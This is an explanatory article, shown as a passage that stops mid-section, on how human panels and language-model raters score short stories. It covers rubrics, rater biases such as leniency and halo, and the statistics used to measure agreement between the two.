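# Scoring Creative Writing with Human and LLM Raters: Agreement, Bias and Inflated Ratings

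## How people and language models score a story

Scoring creative writing means giving a story a number or a rank that stands for its quality. Teachers, prize juries and psychologists who study creativity have long relied on human readers to do this. Language models, programs that learn from large bodies of text to predict the next word, now write many of the stories being scored. Researchers also use them as scorers, since a model can get through thousands of stories in the time a reader needs for a handful. Human and model scores often differ in how high they are, in how they order the stories, or in whether human or machine authors score higher.

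A human rater is a person who scores a text, and a model rater is a language model prompted or trained to do the same. Technical papers usually call a model rater an LLM judge (LLM is short for large language model).

### What lies behind a number

One way to score a story is to average the marks that several people give it. Suppose a language model writes a story from a prompt used in *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (Nik Khah and Bahreini, 2026), "Write a very short story about the last phone call ever made". Three people each mark it from 1 to 5 for originality and again for effectiveness. Anna gives 4 and 5, Ben 3 and 4, and Carla 2 and 4. The six marks add up to 22, so the story's score is 22 divided by 6, or about 3.7 out of 5.

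The score therefore depends on the raters, the rubric, the scale and the method of averaging. Leaving out Carla's marks would give the same story a 4.0, and counting originality double would give it a 3.4. The average also hides the fact that all three readers think the story works but differ by up to two points on its originality.

The rubric lists the qualities to score and defines each point on the scale. Rubrics for fiction vary widely. *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi, 2026) uses eleven qualities, including fluency, elaboration, novelty, surprise and overall creativity, each scored from 1 (poor) to 5 (excellent). *LLM Review* (2026) uses five qualities from the literature on science fiction writing, including speculative logic and world-building, each scored from 0 to 5, where 0 indicates poor work and possible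 plagiarism. *Art or Artifice?* (Chakrabarty, Laban and colleagues, 2023) instead has raters apply fourteen yes-or-no tests to a story and justify each answer in writing. The story's score is the number of tests it passes.

Each of these rubrics reflects a theory of good fiction. Under Tutone and colleagues' definition of surprise, for example, a quiet story that goes exactly where the reader expects will lose points, even if it is well told.

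### Human panels

Psychologists had to score creative work long before language models could write. Their best-known method is the Consensual Assessment Technique, which Teresa Amabile introduced in 1982. Cseh and Jeffries note in their critical review, *A scattered CAT*, that it has a reputation as a "gold standard". Amabile started from the idea that objective criteria for creativity may be impossible to write down, but that people who know a field recognise creativity when they see it and tend to agree. In *Consensual Assessment*, Hennessey, Amabile and Mueller (2011) restate her working definition that a product is creative to the extent that appropriate observers independently agree that it is.

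To score short stories this way, the researcher recruits judges who know the form and gives them a batch of stories, with no training and no definition of creativity. The judges work alone, and each reads the stories in a different random order, because a shared order could produce agreement that has nothing to do with the stories. They rate the stories against one another rather than against the best fiction they know, since by that standard nearly every student story would be at the bottom of the scale. If the task is new, they also rate technical quality and, where it makes sense, aesthetic appeal, so the researcher can check that the creativity ratings don't just reflect how well made the stories are or how much the judges liked them. The researcher then calculates how closely the judges agree and, if they agree well enough, averages their ratings of each story.

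A score of this kind is relative to the other stories in the batch. Kaufman, Baer and Cole (2009), in *Expertise, Domains, and the Consensual Assessment Technique*, applied the method to stories that college students wrote in ten minutes, and they state that it yields no standard score that researchers could compare across settings. A story that earns a 4 among the students' stories might earn a 2 among published ones. Researchers can partly link the scores from two batches by including the same few stories in both.

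Studies of generated fiction tend to keep Amabile's panel of judges but change the rest of her method. Her judges have no rubric. Chakrabarty and colleagues cite her technique, but they had one group of experts propose the qualities behind the fourteen tests and a new group of ten apply the tests. Tutone and colleagues gave their raters a rubric and one random story at a time, and let them stop whenever they liked. They collected 441 evaluations of 200 stories from 115 people, a little over two per story. Someone who rates only one story has no others in the study to compare it with, so that rating is closer to an absolute one. Participants could also read each story in Italian, the native language of most of them. A language model, Gemini 3 Pro, translated the human-written stories.

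Studies differ on who counts as an appropriate observer. In research on fiction, an expert is usually someone who writes, edits or teaches it, and a general reader is someone who reads it without that background. Kaufman and colleagues' experts were ten published writers, eight of them with graduate degrees in creative writing or English, and their novices were college students. Kaufman and Baer (2012), in *Beyond New and Appropriate*, add a middle group of "quasi-experts", who have more experience than novices but no recognised standing, such as a student on a master's course in art. Chakrabarty and colleagues, however, count students on master's courses in fiction as experts. Hennessey and colleagues require less than Kaufman and Baer do, since their judges must be familiar with the domain but need not have produced creative work in it.

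### How a model rater produces a score

The simplest model rater is a general-purpose language model with a suitable prompt. Tutone and colleagues, who publish their full prompt, use Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta. Half of the stories it scores were written by people on a Reddit forum and half by five other models: Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek-V3.2. They instruct the rater to act as an objective text evaluator and give it the definition of one quality, a scale (5 for clear and unambiguous evidence of the quality, 3 for mixed evidence, 1 for none), the story, and a fixed answer format. The answer consists of a whole number from 1 to 5, a justification of at most 30 words, and a short supporting excerpt. The model generates this answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and a script can then extract the number.

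Small choices in such a prompt matter. The instructions prescribe a 3 for any text that is ambiguous or too short to judge, which pushes doubtful cases to the middle. The labels on the model's scale describe evidence, while the human raters' scale ran from poor to excellent, so a 5 does not mean quite the same thing on both. The model also gives its score before its justification. Because it computes each token from the tokens before it, the justification cannot have shaped the score. In *G-EVAL*, Liu, Iter and colleagues (2023) put some of the reasoning first by having the model write a list of evaluation steps from the criteria, then adding that list to the prompt for each text.

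The printed digit is also a coarse reading of what the model computes. Before a token appears, the model assigns a probability to every candidate, and two stories that both come back as a 4 can have different probabilities behind the digit. Liu and colleagues, who worked on news summaries and chatbot replies and not on fiction, with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 as raters, turn those probabilities into a finer score. They multiply each possible score *s* by its probability *p(s)* and add up the results:

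score = Σ *p(s)* × *s*

If a model gives a story a 3 with probability 0.1, a 4 with 0.6 and a 5 with 0.3, the story's score is the weighted average, 4.2. If the probabilities of 3 and 5 are swapped, the score is 3.8. A rater that reported only the most likely score would give both stories a 4. GPT-4 did not supply token probabilities at the time, so Liu and colleagues ran each prompt twenty times with random sampling and estimated the probabilities from how often each score appeared.

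Repeated calls can also reduce random variation in scores. Models usually pick tokens partly at random, so the same prompt can return a 4 now and a 5 later. *LLM Review* has GPT-4o score each story three times and takes the mean. Tutone and colleagues also run everything three times, with a separate call for each quality, for a total of 33 calls per story. The mean of several calls is steadier than a single score but no more accurate, because a rater that scores every text a point too high will do so on every call. Sunkavalli (2026) stresses this in *LLM Judges as Raters*, a paper on student essays. Three calls to one model are therefore not equivalent to scores from three readers, whose tastes differ.

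Developers can also train a model rater on people's choices. This usually produces a reward model, a language model that returns a number for a text instead of more text. *LitBench* (2025) builds one for stories by adding a small layer that converts a language model's last internal state into a number, then adjusting the whole model until the story that people preferred tends to get the higher number. *RLMR* (2025) trains its writing reward model from Tencent's Hunyuan-Large on 200,000 examples, each with a prompt, two responses and a person's choice between them.

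The mathematics behind both is the Bradley–Terry model of 1952, which links the scores *r* of two texts to the chance that a person prefers text A to text B:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*r*_A − *r*_B))

A text that scores 2 has a 73% chance of being preferred to one that scores 1, and the chance is the same for scores of 12 and 11, because the formula uses only the difference. For this reason, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, treats a reward model as a proxy and not as "an absolute measurement device". A score of 2 is meaningful only in comparison with another text's score. This is enough for some purposes. In one test in *StoryAlign* (2026), Llama 3.1 8B writes sixteen stories for each prompt and a reward model selects the best, which requires only a ranking.

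### One story at a time, or two

A single-story score is a number a rater gives to one story on its own. In a pairwise comparison, the rater decides which of two stories is better without giving either a number.

*Right in the Right Way* (2026) uses a pairwise prompt for a Gemini rater. The prompt presents two stories, A and B, and tells the rater to weigh fit to the writing prompt, coherence, imagery, tension and narrative substance. It tells the rater not to choose a story merely because it is shorter, and it requires a brief explanation followed by a letter. Nik Khah and Bahreini leave out the explanation. Their prompt ends just before the letter, at "The more creative response is Response", and they read the probabilities of A and B as the next token. This works even with raw models that cannot follow instructions. They needed such a method because they were comparing stages of training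 in two small model families, OLMo-2 and Zephyr, with each family judging the other's stories.

Model raters can prefer the story in a particular slot, so careful researchers show each pair in both orders and average the results. If a story has a 0.7 chance of winning in slot A and a 0.5 chance in slot B, its score is 0.6.

A rater who compares stories doesn't have to decide what a 4 means. *Is It All Relative?*, a psychology paper about rating people (on job performance, for instance) rather than texts, reports that studies of both methods found evidence that comparative ratings are more valid than absolute ones. But comparison takes more work. Twenty stories make 190 pairs, which require 380 calls if each pair is shown in both orders, while giving each story one overall score takes twenty. Comparison also doesn't show how good a story is, since the best of twenty bad stories still wins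 all its comparisons. Amabile's technique falls somewhere between the two methods, because her judges give each story a number but decide on it by looking at the other stories. A prompted model that sees one story per call can't do this, because it has no access to the earlier calls.

### Rater effects

Specialists in educational testing have names for the ways in which a rater's numbers mislead, and the names fit people and models equally well.

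Severity is a rater's tendency to score consistently lower than other raters on the same texts, and leniency is the tendency to score higher. If Anna gives three stories 3, 4 and 5 and Carla gives them 2, 3 and 4, Carla is one point more severe, though they rank the stories in the same order.

Halo occurs when a rater's general impression of a story influences scores that should be separate. A reader who loves the prose of a story with a worn-out plot might give it a 5 for both fluency and originality, even though the plot, judged separately, would have earned a 2. Halo is hard to prove from scores alone because some stories are good in every respect, so Sunkavalli counts only the correlation between scores that real differences in ability do not explain. Tutone and colleagues use separate calls to guard against halo. They first asked for all eleven scores in one answer, but stopped because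 the scores were too closely correlated.

Range compression means using only a narrow part of the scale. For example, a rater might give 3, 3, 3, 4 and 4 to five stories that a careful reader would mark 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. Liu and colleagues devised their weighted score partly because they noticed that one digit, such as 3 on a five-point scale, often dominates a model's answers.

A ceiling effect occurs when so many scores are at the top of the scale that they no longer show differences among good texts. For example, four stories that a reader would score 3, 4, 4 and 5 might all receive a 5. This is the hardest of these faults to correct. A researcher who knows that a rater is one point too severe can add the point back, and can stretch compressed scores if some spread remains, but can't rank texts with identical scores from the scores alone.

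### Three views

One view is that models can replace human raters, because a capable model with a sensible rubric comes close enough to human judgement. *LLM Review* uses GPT-4o on this premise. A second view is that only people can score fiction, because a story's quality lies in its effect on readers. A third view is that a model should score every story and people should score a sample, which researchers can then use to correct the model's scores. Sunkavalli recommends a similar approach for essays.

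These views differ on whether the model should match the judgement of experts or of general readers, and on whether model raters favour machine-written text too much. They also differ on whether high ratings come from good stories, lenient raters or a badly designed scale. Many studies set a mean-rating threshold, calling a system good if its stories average, say, 4 out of 5. Whether passing it proves anything depends on who gave the ratings and what they understood a 4 to mean.

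## How agreement between raters is measured, and what each measure misses

Anyone who wants to replace human raters with a model, or to argue against it, needs a number for how closely the two agree. Researchers have about a dozen to choose from, and on the same scores one can come out near perfect and another worse than chance. Suppose a reader and a model each score ten stories from 1 to 5:

| Story | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
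|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reader | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Model | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The model scores each of the first nine stories one point higher than the reader does. Both give the tenth a 5, the highest possible score. The reader's mean is 3.3 and the model's is 4.2. An editor who accepted every story rated 4 or higher would take four stories using the reader's scores and eight using the model's.

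### Counting matches

Exact agreement is the share of stories with identical scores, here 10%. Some papers also report agreement within one point, here 100%. Neither measure corrects for chance agreement, so two raters who give mostly 4s will often match even if they haven't read the stories.

Cohen's kappa, which dates from 1960, corrects for luck. It compares the observed share of matches, *P*ₒ, with the share *P*ₑ that would turn up if each rater kept the same mix of scores but dealt them out at random:

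κ = (*P*ₒ − *P*ₑ) / (1 − *P*ₑ)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The reader gives a 3 to 40% of the stories and the model to 20%, so by chance both would give a 3 to 0.4 × 0.2 = 8% of them. The same calculation for the 4s and 5s adds 12% and 4%, so the agreement expected by chance, *P*ₑ, is 0.24. The observed agreement is 0.10, which makes kappa (0.10 − 0.24) / (1 − 0.24), or about −0.18. Kappa is negative because the two scores are nearly always one point apart, so they match less often than they would by chance.

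Fleiss' kappa extends the idea to three or more raters, and suits yes-or-no verdicts like those in Chakrabarty and colleagues' fourteen tests. For each story, the researcher works out what share of the possible pairs of raters gave the same score, then averages those shares to get *P̄*. Chance agreement comes from *q*, the share of all the scores, from all raters together, that fall in a given category:

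κ = (*P̄* − Σ*q*²) / (1 − Σ*q*²)

Pooling the scores in this way raises chance agreement in the example to 0.285 and lowers kappa to −0.26.

Both kappas treat a 4 against a 5 as no better than a 1 against a 5, which makes little sense on a rating scale. Weighted kappa gives partial credit for near misses. The most common version, quadratically weighted kappa, penalises each miss by the square of its size:

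κ_w = 1 − (observed mean squared difference) / (mean squared difference expected by chance)

With nine one-point differences and one exact match, the observed squared difference averages 0.9. The average expected by chance is the variance of the reader's scores (0.81) plus the variance of the model's (0.56) plus the squared gap between their means (0.81), or 2.18. Weighted kappa is therefore 0.59. If the penalty grows with the distance instead of its square, weighted kappa is only 0.24, so a "weighted kappa" has to be reported with its weights.

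A rater with the same mean as the reader and the same spread as this model, but a correlation of only 0.60 with the reader, would also get a quadratic kappa of 0.59. Leniency and bad ordering both lower the coefficient, so kappa alone isn't enough to tell which one caused the drop.

Krippendorff's alpha works from disagreement:

α = 1 − *D*ₒ / *D*ₑ

Here *D*ₒ is the average disagreement between scores of the same story, and *D*ₑ is the average disagreement between scores drawn from the whole pool. The researcher chooses how to measure disagreement. In the example, alpha is 0.52 (1 − 0.90 / 1.87) with squared differences, but −0.20 if every mismatch counts the same. Alpha can also be calculated when some scores are missing, which is useful in studies like Tutone and colleagues', where volunteers stopped whenever they liked.

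*Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026), a guide to these measures, equates alpha with Cohen's kappa when there are two raters and unordered categories. This is slightly wrong, because alpha pools the raters' scores, as Fleiss' kappa does, and differs from Fleiss' kappa only by a correction for small samples. With a thousand stories in the same proportions as these ten, alpha would be −0.26, while Cohen's kappa would still be −0.18.

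### Why correlation does not register leniency

Pearson's correlation, *r*, measures how close the points come to a straight line when the model's scores are plotted against the reader's. With *h* for the reader's scores, *m* for the model's and a bar for each mean:

*r* = Σ(*h* − *h̄*)(*m* − *m̄*) / √(Σ(*h* − *h̄*)² × Σ(*m* − *m̄*)²)

In the example, *r* is 6.4 / √(8.1 × 5.6), or 0.95. The formula subtracts each rater's mean from their scores, so adding a point to every story has no effect. The division then removes any stretching or squeezing of the scale. Here *r* is below 1 only because of the tenth story, the only one on which the raters agree.

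Spearman's correlation, ρ, applies the same formula to ranks, with tied stories sharing their average rank. It comes to 0.98. Kendall's correlation, τ, looks at pairs of stories. It takes the number of pairs that both raters put in the same order, *C*, subtracts the number they put in opposite orders, *D*, and divides by the number of pairs, *N*. The usual version for tied scores also removes each rater's ties, *T*:

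τ_b = (*C* − *D*) / √((*N* − *T_h*)(*N* − *T_m*))

Ten stories make 45 pairs. The reader gives both stories the same score in 10 pairs, and the model does so in 13. They put 32 pairs in the same order and none in opposite orders, so τ_b is 0.96. Neither rank measure detects leniency, because both use only the order of the scores, which leniency doesn't change.

The intraclass correlation, or ICC, splits the variance of the scores into parts. In the example, real differences between stories account for 0.71, the gap between the raters' means for 0.40, and everything else for 0.05. The consistency form ignores the gap between the raters, and the absolute-agreement form counts it as error:

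ICC (consistency) = story / (story + residual) = 0.71 / 0.76 = 0.93

ICC (absolute agreement) = story / (story + rater + residual) = 0.71 / 1.16 = 0.61

A paper that reports "an ICC of 0.93" without naming the form has left out the part that matters most for inflated ratings. The effect is easiest to see if the model's scores all drop by one point, which removes nearly all of its leniency and changes nothing else:

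| Measure | Original scores | Model scores one point lower |
|---|---|---|
| Exact agreement | 10% | 90% |
| Cohen's kappa | −0.18 | 0.85 |
| Fleiss' kappa | −0.26 | 0.85 |
| Quadratically weighted kappa | 0.59 | 0.93 |
| Krippendorff's alpha (squared differences) | 0.52 | 0.93 |
| ICC, absolute agreement | 0.61 | 0.93 |
| ICC, consistency | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| Pearson | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Spearman | 0.98 | 0.98 |
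| Kendall | 0.96 | 0.96 |

Real model raters can also agree with people on the order of texts better than chance while differing widely in severity. Sunkavalli's twelve essay raters all correlated with human scores at between 0.47 and 0.56, but their severity spanned 219 points out of 1,000. *Right Order, Wrong Scale* (Lyu and Thompson, 2026) used AI responses to workplace tasks, not fiction, and compared 33 set-ups of model raters with people who had done those jobs. On its nine-point scale, a 7 meant that a response was usable without edits. Twenty-five of the set-ups scored at least 0.60 for putting pairs of responses in the workers' order, where 0.50 is chance. But the share of responses rated as usable ranged from 3.0% to 97.9% across set-ups, compared with 61.1% for the workers. Claude Opus 4.7's ratings averaged 3.2 points below the workers'.

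Comparing means would catch that, but it isn't enough on its own either. In the same study, GPT-OSS-120B's mean was within 0.12 points of the workers' mean, yet its pass rate was about 17 percentage points higher because its compressed scores clustered near the cut-off. Llama 3.3 70B, which Tutone and colleagues used to score fiction, gave so many tied scores that it ordered only 5% of the pairs on which workers had a preference. It agreed with the workers on 63% of those it ordered. With half credit for each tie, its accuracy was 51%, barely above the 50% expected by chance.

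Correlations also depend on how varied the stories are. If the ten stories were so alike that real differences between them contributed a variance of 0.05 instead of 0.71, the consistency ICC would fall from 0.93 to 0.50, even if the raters were just as careful. *M-GATE* (2026), a multilingual language benchmark, therefore disregards agreement calculated within a single band of quality. It reports ordinal alpha, Pearson correlation, exact and within-one agreement, and the signed difference between the model and human means. These measures also suit fiction, because each covers something another misses.

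### When nearly every story gets the same score

Cohen's kappa can fall sharply when one score dominates, even if exact agreement stays the same. For example, a reader and a model might score 100 stories as either 4 or 5. If they both give 45 stories a 4 and another 45 a 5, and disagree on the last ten, with each giving the higher score to five, exact agreement is 90%, chance agreement is 50%, and kappa is 0.80. If they instead both give 90 stories a 4 and disagree on the other ten in the same way, exact agreement is still 90%. But each rater now gives a 4 to 95 stories, so chance agreement rises to 0.95² + 0.05², or 90.5%, and kappa falls to −0.05.

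Cicchetti and Feinstein described this paradox in 1990. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) leaves kappa out for this reason, and reports two alternatives alongside raw agreement. One, PABAK, fixes chance agreement at the level for equally common categories, and gives 0.80 for both batches. The other, Gwet's AC1, uses a chance term that shrinks as one category takes over:

*P*ₑ = Σ*q*(1 − *q*) / (*K* − 1)

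Here *K* is the number of categories. The lopsided batch has a chance term of 0.095 and an AC1 of 0.89.

Whether 0.89 or −0.05 describes the agreement better depends on what the scores are for. The 0.89 would badly mislead someone using the model to find the best stories, because the model chose none of the five that the reader picked as best in the lopsided batch. For someone who only wanted to know how often the model's and reader's scores match, −0.05 would be the misleading figure. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) recommends reporting raw and chance-corrected agreement side by side, which takes no extra effort. Reporting both matters for fiction because inflated ratings cluster on one or two scores.

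Raw agreement usually overstates how well raters agree, because some matches happen by chance. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) tested 21 model raters on MT-Bench, a set of chat questions, and found exact agreement 34 to 41 percentage points above kappa for every one. The best of them, Gemini 3.1 Pro, had 85% agreement and a kappa of 0.51, which implies that chance alone would have produced about 69% agreement. Labels such as "moderate" or "substantial" don't help much in interpreting kappa. James notes that researchers have never agreed on the cut-offs, and a kappa of 0.5 means something different when most ratings fall in one category than when they are evenly spread.

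### Agreement on stories and agreement on systems

Many studies compare language models as writers rather than individual stories, so they average each system's scores and check whether human and model raters rank the systems alike. Chhun, Suchanek and Clavel (2024), in *Do Language Models Enjoy Their Own Stories?*, define correlation at two levels. Story-level correlation, which they call overall correlation, compares two lists of scores with one entry per story. System-level correlation averages the scores of each system's stories, then compares two lists with one entry per system.

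The 1,056 short stories, now of historical interest, were written by people and by early systems such as GPT-2. GPT-3.5 and small open models from the Llama 2 and Mistral families rated them. The models' ratings had a moderate to weak correlation with human scores across individual stories, but a very high one across systems. Human ratings show a similar pattern. *Of Human Criteria and Automatic Metrics* (2022), which introduced most of these stories, found that human ratings of different qualities, such as coherence and surprise, correlate more strongly across systems than across stories.

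Human and model scores can correlate much more strongly for system averages than for single stories, because averaging shrinks the variance that the two raters don't share. Suppose the true differences between systems have a variance of 0.1, and every single-story score, human or model, also contains a variance of 0.9 that the raters don't share. At story level, they correlate at 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9), or 0.10. Averaging 100 stories per system cuts the unshared variance to 0.009, and the correlation rises to 0.1 / 0.109, or 0.92. In this example, the model's scores don't indicate which of two stories by the same system is better. The model could reach 0.92 by recognising each system's style and scoring that style about right.

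Averaging more ratings reduces noise but not bias. *The statistical advantage of automatic NLG metrics at the system level* (Wei and Jia, 2021) examines this problem in machine translation and news summarization, using automatic metrics that predate LLM raters. It treats human scores as unbiased but noisy, and metric scores as biased but steady. In 10% of translation comparisons, the metric BERTScore disagreed with people about which of two systems was better, mostly because of bias. A steady rater can still identify the better system more reliably than a small human panel, especially when the systems are close in quality. For story ratings, the effect on rankings depends on the kind of bias. A model that scores every system 0.9 points too high still ranks them correctly, but one that favors a particular system's style can rank them wrongly, and scoring more stories only makes that wrong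 ranking more stable.

Han and Kim (2026), in *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, put this to the test with current model raters. They took 4,000 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote for the better of two anonymous chat replies, and had five models judge the same replies from nine systems. They had predicted in advance that the rankings would hold up in spite of low agreement on single votes. Agreement on single votes was indeed low, with a median kappa of 0.22, but the rankings did not hold up:

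| Model rater | Kappa, single comparisons | Kendall's τ, ranking of systems |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.30 | 0.89 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.27 | 0.89 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.22 | 0.67 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.20 | 0.67 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.05 | 0.17 |

Nine systems make 36 pairs, so a τ of 0.89 means 2 pairs are in the wrong order and 0.17 means 15 are. Haiku and Flash-Lite were more consistent than people. They settled 22 of the 23 clear-cut pairs with 25 verdicts per pair, while 8 of those pairs needed 50 or more human votes. GPT-6 Luna failed to settle 16 of the 23 with up to 100 verdicts per pair. Luna also favoured Anthropic's systems much more than human voters did, and averaging its verdicts does not remove that bias. The kappas are low partly because each comparison has only one human vote.

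A high system-level correlation can also result from choosing systems that are easy to tell apart. *Tangled up in BLEU* (2020) showed for machine translation that a few very bad or very good systems can create a strong correlation even when there is none among the rest. *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (2025) points out that, for search engines, adding more varied systems raises the correlation without showing that the rater can distinguish between the best ones. Chhun and colleagues used stories from sources ranging from weak early generators to human writers, which probably explains part of their very high correlations. The correlation is also unstable when there are only a few systems. In *Human vs Automatic Metrics* (2018), a study of short generated texts, all the sentence-level correlations between metrics and human judgement were statistically significant, but only one system-level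 correlation was.

### Is agreement among humans a ceiling?

Researchers often defend a weak correlation between model and human raters by pointing out that the humans barely agreed with each other. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026) call human agreement "the practical ceiling", since no model can reasonably be expected to agree with raters more than they agree among themselves. They had 162 people each use one of six GPT and Claude models, from GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 Haiku to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, to make images, write job-application messages and invent funny acronyms. GPT-5 scored the results, and three members of the research group scored 54 items of each kind. The average correlation between pairs of these three raters was 0.28 for the messages.

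The claim sounds like common sense, but it is false. When two people's scores correlate at 0.28, noise in both sets of scores holds the figure down. A rater with no noise would suffer only from the other person's, and would correlate with a single person at √0.28, or 0.53. Morabito and colleagues compared GPT-5 with the mean of three people, which is steadier still. The Spearman–Brown formula gives the reliability of a mean of *n* raters from their average correlation ρ:

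reliability = *n*ρ / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

For three raters at 0.28, the reliability of the mean score is 0.84 / 1.56, or about 0.54. A perfect rater would correlate with that mean at the square root of its reliability. *SCRIBE* (2026), a study of word meaning and the brain, uses this square root as its noise ceiling. For the messages, the ceiling is about 0.73 rather than 0.28. Ten raters like these would raise it to about 0.89.

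The results of Morabito and colleagues contradict their claim that GPT-5's low correlations with the human mean on messages and acronyms are due more to the subjectivity of the tasks than to the model. On images, GPT-5 correlated with the human mean at 0.575, well above the 0.387 between people but below the proper ceiling of about 0.81. On messages it reached 0.171 out of a possible 0.73, and on acronyms 0.156 out of 0.68. The ceiling drops only slightly from images to acronyms, while GPT-5's correlation drops by more than two thirds. With 54 messages the margin of error is wide, roughly −0.10 to 0.42, but even the top of that range is far below 0.73.

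They also report that, averaged over the three tasks, GPT-5 agreed with people about as well as people agreed with each other (0.301 against 0.298). However, this compares GPT-5 with the mean of three raters and each person with only one other rater. If GPT-5 were also compared with single raters, its average correlation would be about 0.44 for images (against 0.39 between people), 0.12 for messages (against 0.28) and 0.11 for acronyms (against 0.23). It would agree with a rater more than another person does on images, but only about half as much or less on the two writing tasks.

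Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge*, measured the same distortion on answers to everyday questions in eight Indian languages. Five models (DeepSeek-R1, GPT-4, Grok 4, Mistral Large 3 and Llama 3.3 70B) correlated with single human raters at 0.418 on the most objective criterion. Against the mean of three raters, the correlation rose to 0.519, which would have put the models above the 0.474 correlation between people. To correct for this, they hold out one person and compare both that person and the model with the mean of the others. *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy* (2026) skips this step when it reports that a model rater matched the mean of 16 experts better than the experts matched one another.

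A model can be compared with several human benchmarks, and these can be far apart. In *Interpretable, Fairly Evaluated Automated L2 Speaking Assessment that Beats the Single-Human Ceiling* (2026), 80 trained raters scored 140 recordings of people speaking a second language. Two raters' scores correlated at 0.39 on average. A single rater's scores correlated with the group's at about 0.6 on average, though the median rater reached 0.73 and a perfect rater could have reached 0.99. A model that correlated with the group at 0.8 would beat the typical rater but still fall well short of 0.99.

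Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022) show in *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance* that a model can agree with annotators more than they agree with each other. They simulated two annotators who sorted items into two classes with a good deal of randomness, then trained a simple statistical model on their labels. The annotators agreed with each other at a kappa of only 0.16, but the model agreed with them at about 0.35 because it had learned the rule behind the labels without the randomness. The advantage disappears if the model misses enough of what the annotators respond to. This is a serious concern for fiction, and a simulation can't show whether today's model raters capture enough of what human raters respond to.

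High agreement among models is not evidence that they agree with people. When Mukherjee and colleagues had five models rate how acceptable the language was, a subjective criterion, the models agreed with one another about as well as people did (0.356 against 0.357), but their ratings correlated with people's at only 0.207.

When human scores are unreliable, even a perfect rater can't correlate strongly with them. For the stories in Chhun and colleagues' study, *The Reader is the Metric* (2025) lists ICCs of 0.29 to 0.56 for the crowd workers' averaged scores. A perfect rater would therefore correlate with those averages at very roughly 0.54 to 0.75, depending on the quality scored. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) had people rate how cautious, wordy or bold 25 models were. Averages of dozens of ratings per model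 still had reliabilities of only 0.31 to 0.62, which limits any correlation with them to about 0.55 to 0.78. The combined ratings of Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had an average correlation of 0.51 with the human ratings, which is much closer to the maximum possible than it appears.

All of these calculations treat disagreement between readers as noise, but some disagreement about fiction is a matter of taste. If one reader reliably loves bleak endings and another hates them, a model that had learned the first reader's preferences could predict that reader's scores better than the formula allows. A model that matched the average score perfectly might match neither reader. Researchers can separate taste from noise by having the same people score the same stories again some weeks later and checking which differences between readers persist, since those reflect taste.

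## The case for letting model raters stand in for human readers

The case for scoring stories with a language model is practical. Researchers argue that human panels are slow, expensive and hard to repeat, that readers often disagree with one another, and that a model's scores come close enough to readers' average opinion for the decision at hand. That decision is usually about systems, such as which of two models writes better or whether a new training method helped, and seldom about the quality of a particular story.

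### Cost and repeatability

In *Can Large Language Models Be an Alternative to Human Evaluation?*, Chiang and Lee (2023) paid an English teacher US$140 to score 200 stories, and a language model did the same work for less than US$5. Recruiting the teachers and collecting their scores took over a week, while the model took a few hours.

The speed of model raters matters most in training. Developers can improve a model's writing by having it produce many drafts and rewarding the better ones. Every draft needs a score, and no panel of readers could score them fast enough. *POLARIS* (2026) trains a small model to write long stories and uses Gemini 3 Flash to score its drafts. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro then rate the finished model on public writing benchmarks. Using different raters for training and testing makes it less likely that the model has only learned to write what one rater scores highly.

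Model ratings are also easier to repeat. Anyone with the same model, prompt and settings can run the test again, whereas repeating a human study means finding new people or bringing back the old ones, who have already read the stories. Chiang and Lee's teachers also said they needed time to settle on a standard, so they may have treated the early stories differently from the late ones. A model given one story per call doesn't shift its standard in this way. But the test can be repeated only while the same model is available. Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs instead of Human Judges?*, warn that companies can retrain or retire a closed model at any time, and OpenAI has since retired the one that cost Chiang and Lee less than US$5.

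Models are also consistent from one call to the next. Chhun and colleagues had Beluga-13B, a small open model, score each story three times. The intraclass correlation among its scores was between 0.80 and 0.93, depending on the criterion, compared with 0.28 to 0.56 among the human raters. This comparison favors the model, because its scores all came from the same model, while the human scores came from different people.

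### People's stories against GPT-2's

Repeatable scores are useful only if they track quality. Chiang and Lee tested this with 200 stories by people on Reddit and 200 by GPT-2, a model from 2019, all written to the same prompts. Three English teachers and four language models scored each story from 1 to 5 on grammar, cohesion, relevance to the prompt and how enjoyable it was. All of these models are now history. The average scores for enjoyment were:

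| Rater | Human stories | GPT-2 stories | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| English teachers | 3.78 | 2.59 | 1.19 |
| ChatGPT (early version) | 2.44 | 1.59 | 0.85 |
| T0 | 3.18 | 3.00 | 0.18 |
| text-davinci-003 | 3.99 | 3.84 | 0.15 |
| text-curie-001 | 2.85 | 2.86 | −0.01 |

The teachers, ChatGPT and text-davinci-003 all scored the human stories higher than GPT-2's on all four qualities. T0 and text-curie-001 showed no clear preference. T0's gap for enjoyment was slightly larger than text-davinci-003's, but T0's scores varied far more, and it rated GPT-2's stories higher on cohesion. Rewording the instructions moved text-davinci-003's averages by up to about a quarter of a point but never put GPT-2's stories ahead. Earlier research had found that crowd workers could not tell the two sets of stories apart, so the best models did better than the cheap human panel that many researchers would have hired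 instead.

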